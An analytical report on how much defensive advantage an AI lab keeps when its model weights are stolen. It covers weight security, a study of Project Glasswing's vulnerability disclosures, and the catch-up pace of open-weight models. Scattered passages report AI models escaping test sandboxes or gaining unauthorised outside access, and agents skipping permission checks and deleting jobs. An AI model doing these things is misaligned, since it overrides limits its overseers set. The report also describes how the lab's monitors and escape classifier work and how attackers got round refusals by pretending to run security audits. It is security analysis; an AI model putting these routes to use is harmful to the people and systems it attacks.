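# What remains of an AI developer's defensive advantage after its model weights are stolen

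## What is a lab's AI advantage in defence, and what would a thief take?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The companies, or "labs", that train frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. They also use the models to check their own software for security flaws, review changes that engineers propose, and search activity records for signs of trouble. This gives the labs an advantage over attackers with weaker tools. Part of that advantage comes from the weights, which are stored in files that an attacker could copy.

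In a hypothetical case, a lab uses its best model to audit the software that runs its computing clusters. In a month the model finds forty previously unknown flaws, and engineers fix thirty of them. Before they fix the last ten, an intruder copies the model's weights. Both sides can now run the same model, but the lab also has its thirty repairs, a list of the ten remaining flaws and the means to fix them. The intruder might use the model to find those ten flaws, and perhaps others that the lab missed.

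A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix, or patch, is available. Patch lag is the time between finding a flaw and installing the patch on the systems that need it. In the example, ten flaws are still open because of patch lag. Models already find zero-days inside labs, sometimes without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed test environment.

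The auditing model in the example runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way of working through long tasks. The lab also runs detectors, which are systems that read logs, code or network activity and raise an alarm about an intruder. Some detectors are AI models.

When a lab serves a model to outsiders, it adds refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. Most of these safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic, for example, offers the same weights under two names. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 lacks them, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software, can use it. On tasks that trigger Fable 5's filters, its scores fall to about the level of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without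 those filters.

### What labs do with their own models

Anthropic says that since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, it has used its Claude models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes, or isolated environments, where it trains and tests AI systems. After several of its models gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests, it also began asking unreleased models to break out of the software that isolates them, so that engineers could patch whatever flaws they found. Changes to infrastructure code now go through an automated review before they take effect. Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that sorts events into harmless and suspicious, to detect attempts by a model to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

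Anthropic also uses AI to sort alerts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises the company's account of its internal monitoring. Two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, read samples of the traffic between Anthropic's staff, its software and its AI systems. A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to human researchers. These monitors therefore run on models weaker than Mythos 5, the model a thief would presumably want most.

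Most of these systems monitor the lab's own AI agents. There is less evidence that labs use AI to detect human intruders or outside AI systems working for them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed central logging with "automated anomaly detection" among its protections for weights, but that description would also fit software far simpler than a frontier model. OpenAI has said that it has several layers of protection and uses AI in them, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek news report that gives no details. Public evidence that a frontier lab uses its best models to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems is therefore decent, but evidence that it uses them to guard against spies is much weaker.

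How much of a lab's activity its detectors cover matters as well as how good they are. ai.rud.is retells an episode in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents, so a better detector would have made no difference. Staff found out because of the deletions.

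### Three parts of the advantage

A lab's AI advantage in defence has at least three parts, and a theft affects each differently.

One part is the model gap, which is how much stronger the lab's model is than the attacker's. The gap can be wider than released models suggest, because the strongest model in use inside a lab may be unreleased. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called "Model 2", which showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and other work. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

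The head start comes from the period of exclusive use, when defenders can run the model and attackers have nothing as good. A lab that has had a strong model for six months has had that long to search its code and repair the flaws it found. In the example, the head start amounts to thirty repaired flaws, which stay repaired even if the model is stolen.

A head start helps, though, only if people can act on what the model finds quickly enough. Anthropic had this difficulty when checking the quality of the environments in which it trains models. By the spring of 2026, its automated review was flagging defects that humans had to judge one by one, and Anthropic admits that the problems outpaced its ability to filter or fix them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. These were training defects rather than security flaws, but security work could easily have the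 same bottleneck. If a model finds security flaws faster than engineers can fix them, it produces a long list of unfixed flaws that is itself worth stealing.

The rest of the lab's advantage comes from its knowledge of its own systems and its authority to change them. It has the source code, the logs and a record of how the systems fit together. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. An attacker could not make these changes to the lab's network even with the best model in the world, and very little of this work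 depends on the lab having a better model than anyone else.

### What the weights carry and what they leave behind

Copying the weights closes most of the model gap at once. According to a study of how to secure model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024), weights are valuable to a thief because they embody the data, algorithmic improvements and computing power that went into training. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which estimates cited by RAND put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

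According to RAND, a thief needs two more things to run the copy. One is the architecture, the structure of the model before training begins. It is harder to protect than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. The other is computing power, which the thief must find elsewhere because it does not come with the files. RAND's 2024 estimate for running the model was under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a single pass over a hundred million tokens of code would cost less than $500. A modern audit, in which a model works on a problem for hours and tries things out, would cost much more per line of code, but running a model is still vastly cheaper than training one.

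The thief gets the model as it was when it was copied. The lab still has a lead if the thief took Mythos 5 and the lab is already working with a better model, but not if the thief took the better model.

The theft ends the lab's head start but does not undo the work already done. The thirty repairs stay in place. The weights contain no record of what the model found last month, and the audit reports are stored separately. But the lab can no longer be sure of repairing the remaining ten flaws before anyone else has a comparable tool.

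A thief who takes the weights gains almost none of the lab's position, because the weights include no logs, no passwords and no authority over the lab's machines. But language models can reproduce some passages of their training text, so if the lab trained the model on its internal code, the stolen weights might reveal fragments of that code.

The scaffold is also separate software. A thief who gets the weights without it has to build one or adapt a public one, and the results may be worse. Safeguards that depend on the lab serving the model don't apply to a stolen copy, so the lab loses that way of stopping misuse. In *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic states that it disrupted the activity in every case of misuse it describes. It could do so because the attackers were using Claude through its service. It would have no account to close if the model were running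 on someone else's computers.

All of this assumes that the intruder takes only the weights, which may be too optimistic. RAND describes frontier models as running to terabytes, and an intruder with the time and access to move that much data might also take the scaffold, the source code and the list of ten open flaws, which are all tiny by comparison. In the short run, the list could do more damage than the model, because the thief would know the flaws immediately instead of having to use the model to search for them, and that search might fail.

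Anthropic separates environments of different sensitivity so that a break-in at one does not open the rest. An intruder could reach the weights without seeing the audit reports, or the reverse. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this separation works. Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its weights, but in its August 2026 risk report it redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, as ai.rud.is points out. Any estimate of the defensive advantage that remains after a theft therefore has to specify whether the thief copied only the weights or also took code, logs and findings in a deeper intrusion.

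### How well labs protect the weights

RAND's study also supplies the scale that most people now use to discuss the security of model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study sorts attacking operations into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. A system at a given level should withstand the corresponding class of attacker and all weaker ones.

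| Level | Attackers the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. In its account of the story, carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters attributed the classification to two people familiar with the matter but could not verify it independently.

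Anonymous sourcing calls for some caution, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen thinks stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting what employees can access. She adds that these steps could slow model development, which helps explain why labs have not taken them all. OpenAI had already taken some, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting from 2025. It kept much of its technology on isolated systems and allowed no connection to the internet without specific approval.

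Anthropic's own documents are broadly consistent with this picture. In its February 2026 risk report, the company says it aims to protect weights against most non-state attackers. It explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable means, and sophisticated insiders. Excluding those insiders may explain the words "just below" in the Financial Times story, because SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals. In its August report, Anthropic repeated that its protections were not sufficient against state hackers using advanced methods, and said that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. Its admission of weakness deserves more trust than its claim about other developers, because it has a commercial interest only in saying that its rivals are no better off.

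Anthropic's own practice also differs from what it thinks the industry should do. Its recommendations for all developers include SL4, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Protecting the weights may also get harder over time. The August risk report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, gives several reasons. New computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security, and models' capabilities improve faster than the defences around them. As labs check their customers more strictly and close off other ways of getting at a model without its safeguards, stealing the weights may also become relatively more attractive to determined attackers.

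A security level doesn't measure what happens once protection fails. RAND treated limiting the harm after a theft as outside the scope of its study. If two labs at SL3 both lost their weights, one that had already patched its code could fare much better than one that still had a list of known flaws to fix.

### Whether a theft has happened

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. Accounts of the Financial Times story published a year later describe weak protection against theft but no stolen model. The contractors who gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 did so with a stolen access key, without reaching the model's weights.

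RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time got out irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. These cases show that weights cannot be recalled once they are public, but they reveal little about a lab's defensive advantage, since models of that period could hardly have done much of a company's defensive work.

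OpenAI has also accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities, but not its weights.

A theft could have happened even though none has been confirmed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most such intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the lab might not know. In the example from the start of this section, the lab can drop other work and close the ten open flaws that week only if it notices the theft. Otherwise, its engineers will go on fixing them at a pace that made sense when nobody else had the model.

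## How much is exclusive use of a frontier model worth, and how long does it last?

When a model is stolen, defenders lose at most what exclusive use of it was worth to them. If the model added little to their defences, or if attackers were about to get an equally good one, defenders lose little, however much the developer spent on training.

In 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations a model with unusual hacking ability and kept it from almost everyone else for several months. This was close to an experiment on how much exclusive use is worth and how long the advantage lasts. Software flaws leave a public record, so outsiders can compare what those organisations found with what other companies found over the same period.

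### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only through a programme for defenders, not on general sale. It is a general-purpose model, and its skill at finding flaws and building exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) came from being better at code in general. The launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, lists twelve partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

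Partners were to use the model to defend their own code and open-source software. It cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits, so price was probably not much of an obstacle. IBM joined in May. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries followed in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

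Companies in China and Russia could not join because Anthropic does not offer its services in either country. Since September 2025, its terms have also excluded companies elsewhere with majority Chinese owners. Independent researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software for bounties, got no access either. Attackers were not supposed to have access, but the contractors who used a stolen access key in April had already gained it.

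Anthropic said it held the model back because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the public model Claude Opus 4.6. But these figures come from the company that sells the model, and they don't show how many flaws the same teams would have found with equal effort using other tools.

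### What access did for the firms that had it

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) has a comparison group. The study covers all 176,384 flaws added to the CVE List, the international register of disclosed vulnerabilities, between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appear only in a Chinese national database. The register gives each flaw's date and the products it affects. Mosk used other sources to work out who found each flaw. He identified the flaws that attackers went on to use from two catalogues of known attacks, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

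He follows 13 firms with access, the launch partners and IBM, and compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms. These range from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of home routers, and Anthropic's terms barred all of them for the whole period. For each firm *i* and each month *t* from October 2025 to September 2026, he fits the equation

log(1 + N*ᵢₜ*) = α*ᵢ* + δ*ₜ* + β (Glasswing*ᵢ* × Post*ₜ*) + ε*ᵢₜ*

where N is the number of flaws disclosed in the firm's products. The term α absorbs anything permanent about a firm, such as its size, and δ absorbs anything that affected all firms in a given month. "Glasswing × Post" equals one for a firm with access once its access has begun. So β measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with the model than at firms without it. To read β as the effect of the model, one has to assume that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional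 rate.

Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means that disclosures rose to about 2.2 times the level he would have expected without access. From a baseline of 29 flaws per firm per month, that is about 36 more. Adding Russian firms to the comparison does not change the estimate, but nine Russian firms contributed only ten flaws in total, too few to change it much. The two groups did not clearly diverge in the months before access. Mosk found no effect when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and the estimated effect remains large when any one Glasswing firm is left out.

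The effect is smaller, and the statistical evidence weaker, in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China that were not in the programme at launch, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Here β is 0.339, or about 40% more disclosures. Part of the difference is due to timing. Mosk has to end this comparison in May 2026 because some of those firms may have joined in June, but the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose most from June onwards. These firms could also use good American models that Chinese firms could not. When Mosk allows for access to Claude Opus 4.6, the effect he attributes to Mythos Preview in the Chinese comparison falls to about 63%. That adjustment may go too far, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and he counts the effect of that early use as coming from Opus 4.6.

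The smaller figures may be the better guide for estimating what a stolen model adds. Without a stolen copy, a capable attacker can still try to get past the safeguards on public American models and can download any open-weight model. The stolen model adds only its lead over those models.

The additional flaws were serious, with disclosures of high-impact flaws rising by about 150%. AI most easily finds flaws that cause a crash, but disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so firms were not just clearing a backlog. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32.

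Outside researchers shifted to other vendors' code after the launch. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, compared with researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to be active in any given month. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached software that the model never examined. But the change per person is tiny, about one fewer flaw reported in Glasswing firms' code every two years even for the most exposed group, and part of the fall may continue a decline that began in 2025.

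### Whether attacks fell

More disclosures do not necessarily mean fewer break-ins. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure, fell by about 70%.

The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms, so the fall in the share exploited may not reflect a gain in safety. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. Suppose a group of firms discloses 350 flaws a month and attackers use 6.5 of them, or 1.9%. If the firms then disclose 700 and attackers still use 6.5, the share drops to 0.9% with no drop in attacks. Mosk also explains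 the fall this way, but calls the explanation "suggestive rather than established".

It would be just as wrong to conclude that access prevented nothing. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and before the launch attackers had already largely developed the ones they used between April and September. Mosk's counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. He can say with some confidence that the model found flaws attackers were not using. Defenders most want to know whether attackers would have found the same flaws a year later, which six months of data cannot settle.

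The study has other limits, and some of them bear directly on how much weight the headline number can carry:

- Mosk sees only flaws that somebody disclosed. His estimate implies roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, far below the 10,000 findings that Anthropic reported, so he may be understating how much the model found.
- Anthropic picked the firms, and it picked companies whose software the rest of the economy runs on. A smaller company might gain less.
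- Chinese vendors must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and the rules bar sharing details with most organisations abroad. Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure changed around the launch, but nobody outside can count flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.
- He can see when a vendor ships a fix but not when users install it. That matters a good deal when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by late May.

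### Why the gain from access is not the loss from theft

Mosk measured what happened when defenders got a model that attackers lacked. A theft changes what the attackers have and leaves the defenders' copy alone. Write H(d, a) for the harm that attacks cause, where d is 1 if defenders have the model and 0 if they do not, and a is the same for attackers. Access to Mythos Preview was then worth

H(0,0) − H(1,0)

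while a theft costs

H(1,1) − H(1,0).

These are equal only if H(1,1) equals H(0,0), that is, if defenders are equally well off when both sides have the model and when neither does. There is no particular reason to expect that. Defenders who have used a model for months have already made their repairs, which makes H(1,1) smaller. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and a model very good at writing exploits may help him more than it helps defenders, who have to patch everything. That would make H(1,1) larger. Since no attackers in Mosk's data are known to have had Mythos Preview, his results cannot show which effect is stronger. They also measure disclosures much better than harm.

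A lab also differs from most of the firms in the sample because it can install fixes itself on the clusters it defends. Microsoft's flaws matter because its customers run its products, and it has to wait for them to update. A lab runs a lot of software written by others, including open-source code and products from Glasswing partners, so it also benefits from repairs that others made with the same model.

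In the remaining case, H(0,1), attackers have the model and defenders do not. Government restrictions could create this situation. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, while a stolen copy would have kept working.

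### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The value of exclusive use depends on what attackers would otherwise have to work with. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model under test has to get as far as it can towards a working exploit for each flaw, and its score is the percentage of attack goals that it reaches. Mosk gives these scores for the models of spring and early summer 2026:

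| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | The public, with safeguards | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Anyone, as an open-weight model | 21.4 |

ExploitBench measures how well a model develops exploits "given a vulnerability", according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and does not test whether the model can find the vulnerability. Mosk's main result is about finding flaws, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence of what produced it. A test by the security firm XBOW is more relevant. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the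 source code.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is modest, and OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 only sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models independently of their developers, ranks both among the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. If attackers lacked such a model during the spring, that was partly because OpenAI restricted what the public could do with GPT-5.5. Exclusive use of Mythos Preview therefore depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's own security.

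### How long a lead lasts when nobody steals anything

Safeguards stop mattering once an equally good open-weight model exists, because anyone can download it and remove its refusals. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a reasonable measure of how long exclusive use can last without a theft. AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months in summer 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

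AISI got this range by matching open models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model from five months before it. AISI also ran longer trials on simulated networks. In one, the model must complete a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers the long trials weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up for them.

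AISI also warned that the estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. For a few weeks, it looked as if they might not do so soon. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control of the program, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty.

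Then in August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, announced for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. These counts include only full successes, so they are much lower than scores that give credit for partial progress.

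Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for keeping such models restricted, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But other researchers have since tested the model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used it to attack six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing, working from fixes that Mozilla had published but users had not yet received. This was a real attack on real software, though a narrower feat than finding new flaws.

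It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI and places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 has most likely caught up at building browser exploits but still trails on some other tasks. Even so, it came sooner than Anthropic seems to have expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and one of them had a model close to that class in about two months.

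Some of the catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. This is plausible but unproven. A distilled model learns from another model's answers, and safeguards on public models keep many exploits out of those answers. Imitators can copy even less from a model that only vetted partners can use. If this explanation is right, restricting Mythos Preview delayed rival developers as well as attackers, and a thief with the weights would get the abilities that are hardest to copy from outside.

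### Would an early leak have mattered?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the lead was worth much. In autumn 2026 he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought existing trouble would have accelerated, with more incidents, but would not have suddenly changed in kind. His evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

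This view became harder to maintain in late October, when a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one in the code-hosting software GitLab, became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, a hacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

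The argument has a problem even without Black October, because the quiet weeks after August followed a head start for defenders. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing partners had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, which may partly explain the quiet. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers would have faced software that hardly anyone had yet repaired with its help. The quiet weeks are therefore much weaker evidence about a theft at the beginning than about attackers catching up later.

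### Theft compared with waiting

The cost of a theft depends on how long attackers would otherwise have had to wait. It builds up from the day the thief can run the model until the day he would have had an equal one anyway, and after that the theft makes little further difference, apart from damage already done. If the thief's copy causes additional harm of *h* per month and brings his access forward by *T* months, the loss is roughly *h* × *T*. Mosk's study offers a rough idea of what a model like this adds to a search for flaws, but nobody has measured *h*. *T* is easier. Applying AISI's range of 4 to 7 months gives:

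| When the thief copies the weights | *T* if the lag is 4 months | *T* if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 months | 9 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 4 months |
| Seven months after release | None | None |

If GLM-5.3 is treated as the equal of Mythos Preview, a theft of Mythos Preview on the day it was announced would have given attackers that level of capability about four months early. A theft in July would have gained them about one month. In September, a thief who wanted to build browser exploits could have downloaded GLM-5.3 instead. The stolen copy would have kept some value for longer on tasks where GLM-5.3 still trails.

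The waiting time also depends on the thief. Without the theft, a criminal group would have to wait for somebody to publish a comparable model. A state with strong AI developers of its own may have one before the public does, so it would gain less time by stealing, though it might use that time better.

Another difference between an open-weight release and a theft is that a release gives defenders the model too. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders who had never had access to Mythos Preview could download the new model and start checking their own code. A thief who keeps his copy secret gives them neither the model nor a reason to hurry. This matters most in the first row of the table, where the thief takes a model before release. Only the lab has used the model by then, and every other defender is in the position of H(0,1), facing an attacker whose model they cannot use and may not know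 exists.

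## What can a thief do with the weights that a user of the service cannot?

A thief with a secret copy of a model can use it without the developer knowing. Customers cannot, because every request they send passes through computers that the developer controls. A third kind of attacker gets into the service without permission but never touches the weights. Each of them faces different obstacles:

| | Ordinary user | Unauthorised user of the service | Holder of the weights |
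|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards apply? | Learned refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring | Learned refusals, plus whatever else covers the route in | Learned refusals, until the holder trains them away |
| Who can see the activity? | The developer and the victims | The victims, and the developer if it logs that route | The victims and any security firms they call in |
| Can the developer end access? | Yes | Yes, once it finds out | No |
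| Can the attacker retrain the model? | Only through customisation that the developer offers | No | Yes |

### Customers who misuse the service

Customers can still do serious damage. In September 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude to attack roughly thirty companies and governments, and the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that they had to get past Claude's refusals, which they did by pretending to carry out security audits for their targets. Anthropic blocked their accounts, but by then as many as four break-ins had succeeded.

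A single request in such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time, according to ai.rud.is, and it is moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system that automatically monitors such customers for misuse while letting them keep zero data retention.

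Filters also make the strongest models less useful to attackers who go through the service. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, all the hacking cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models and points to their safeguards as the reason. But attackers may have found the weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. If the safeguards explain the pattern, attackers gain the most new capability by stealing the models whose skills the developer filters most heavily.

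### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, members of a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models started using the model without permission. The group guessed its web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and later proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg revealed the case on 21 April, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) recounts it.

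One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group used that person's credentials and details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training services. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group built simple websites with the model and launched no attacks. Bloomberg's source also said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

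Anthropic's August risk report described an incident that month in which a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers prepare training material, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. This gave them an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip. The route had been open for several weeks and had given access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. It said that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

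These are probably two descriptions of the same event. Both involve contractors, a vendor's systems and access to several models, and the two weeks in the risk report match the gap between 7 and 21 April. The outside tip could have been an enquiry from Bloomberg. But none of these accounts connects the two cases. The Discord story involves one contractor's credentials and a guessed address, while the risk report describes several contractors, more than one vendor and a flaw in a platform. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, quotes a report that it was unclear which vendor the Discord case involved. If the incidents were separate, Anthropic's most restricted model leaked through vendors twice in a month.

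Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but nearly all of the two weeks of exposure had already passed. Its own monitoring did not raise the alarm, and a few people building websites would have produced little for it to detect. The route also ran through the vendor's environment rather than Anthropic's normal service, and it bypassed some safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous biology.

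Even so, Anthropic cut off the contractors' access and checked afterwards what they had done, neither of which it could have done with a stolen copy. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the contractors could hold unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview, but that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

A larger failure on the same vendor platforms shows how useful such records can be. For eleven months, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while the biology filters were off. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording which messages they would have flagged, but Anthropic still had the transcripts. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen them and got 1,197 high-risk results. Most came from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found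 no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could not do the same for a stolen copy, because all the transcripts would be on the thief's computers.

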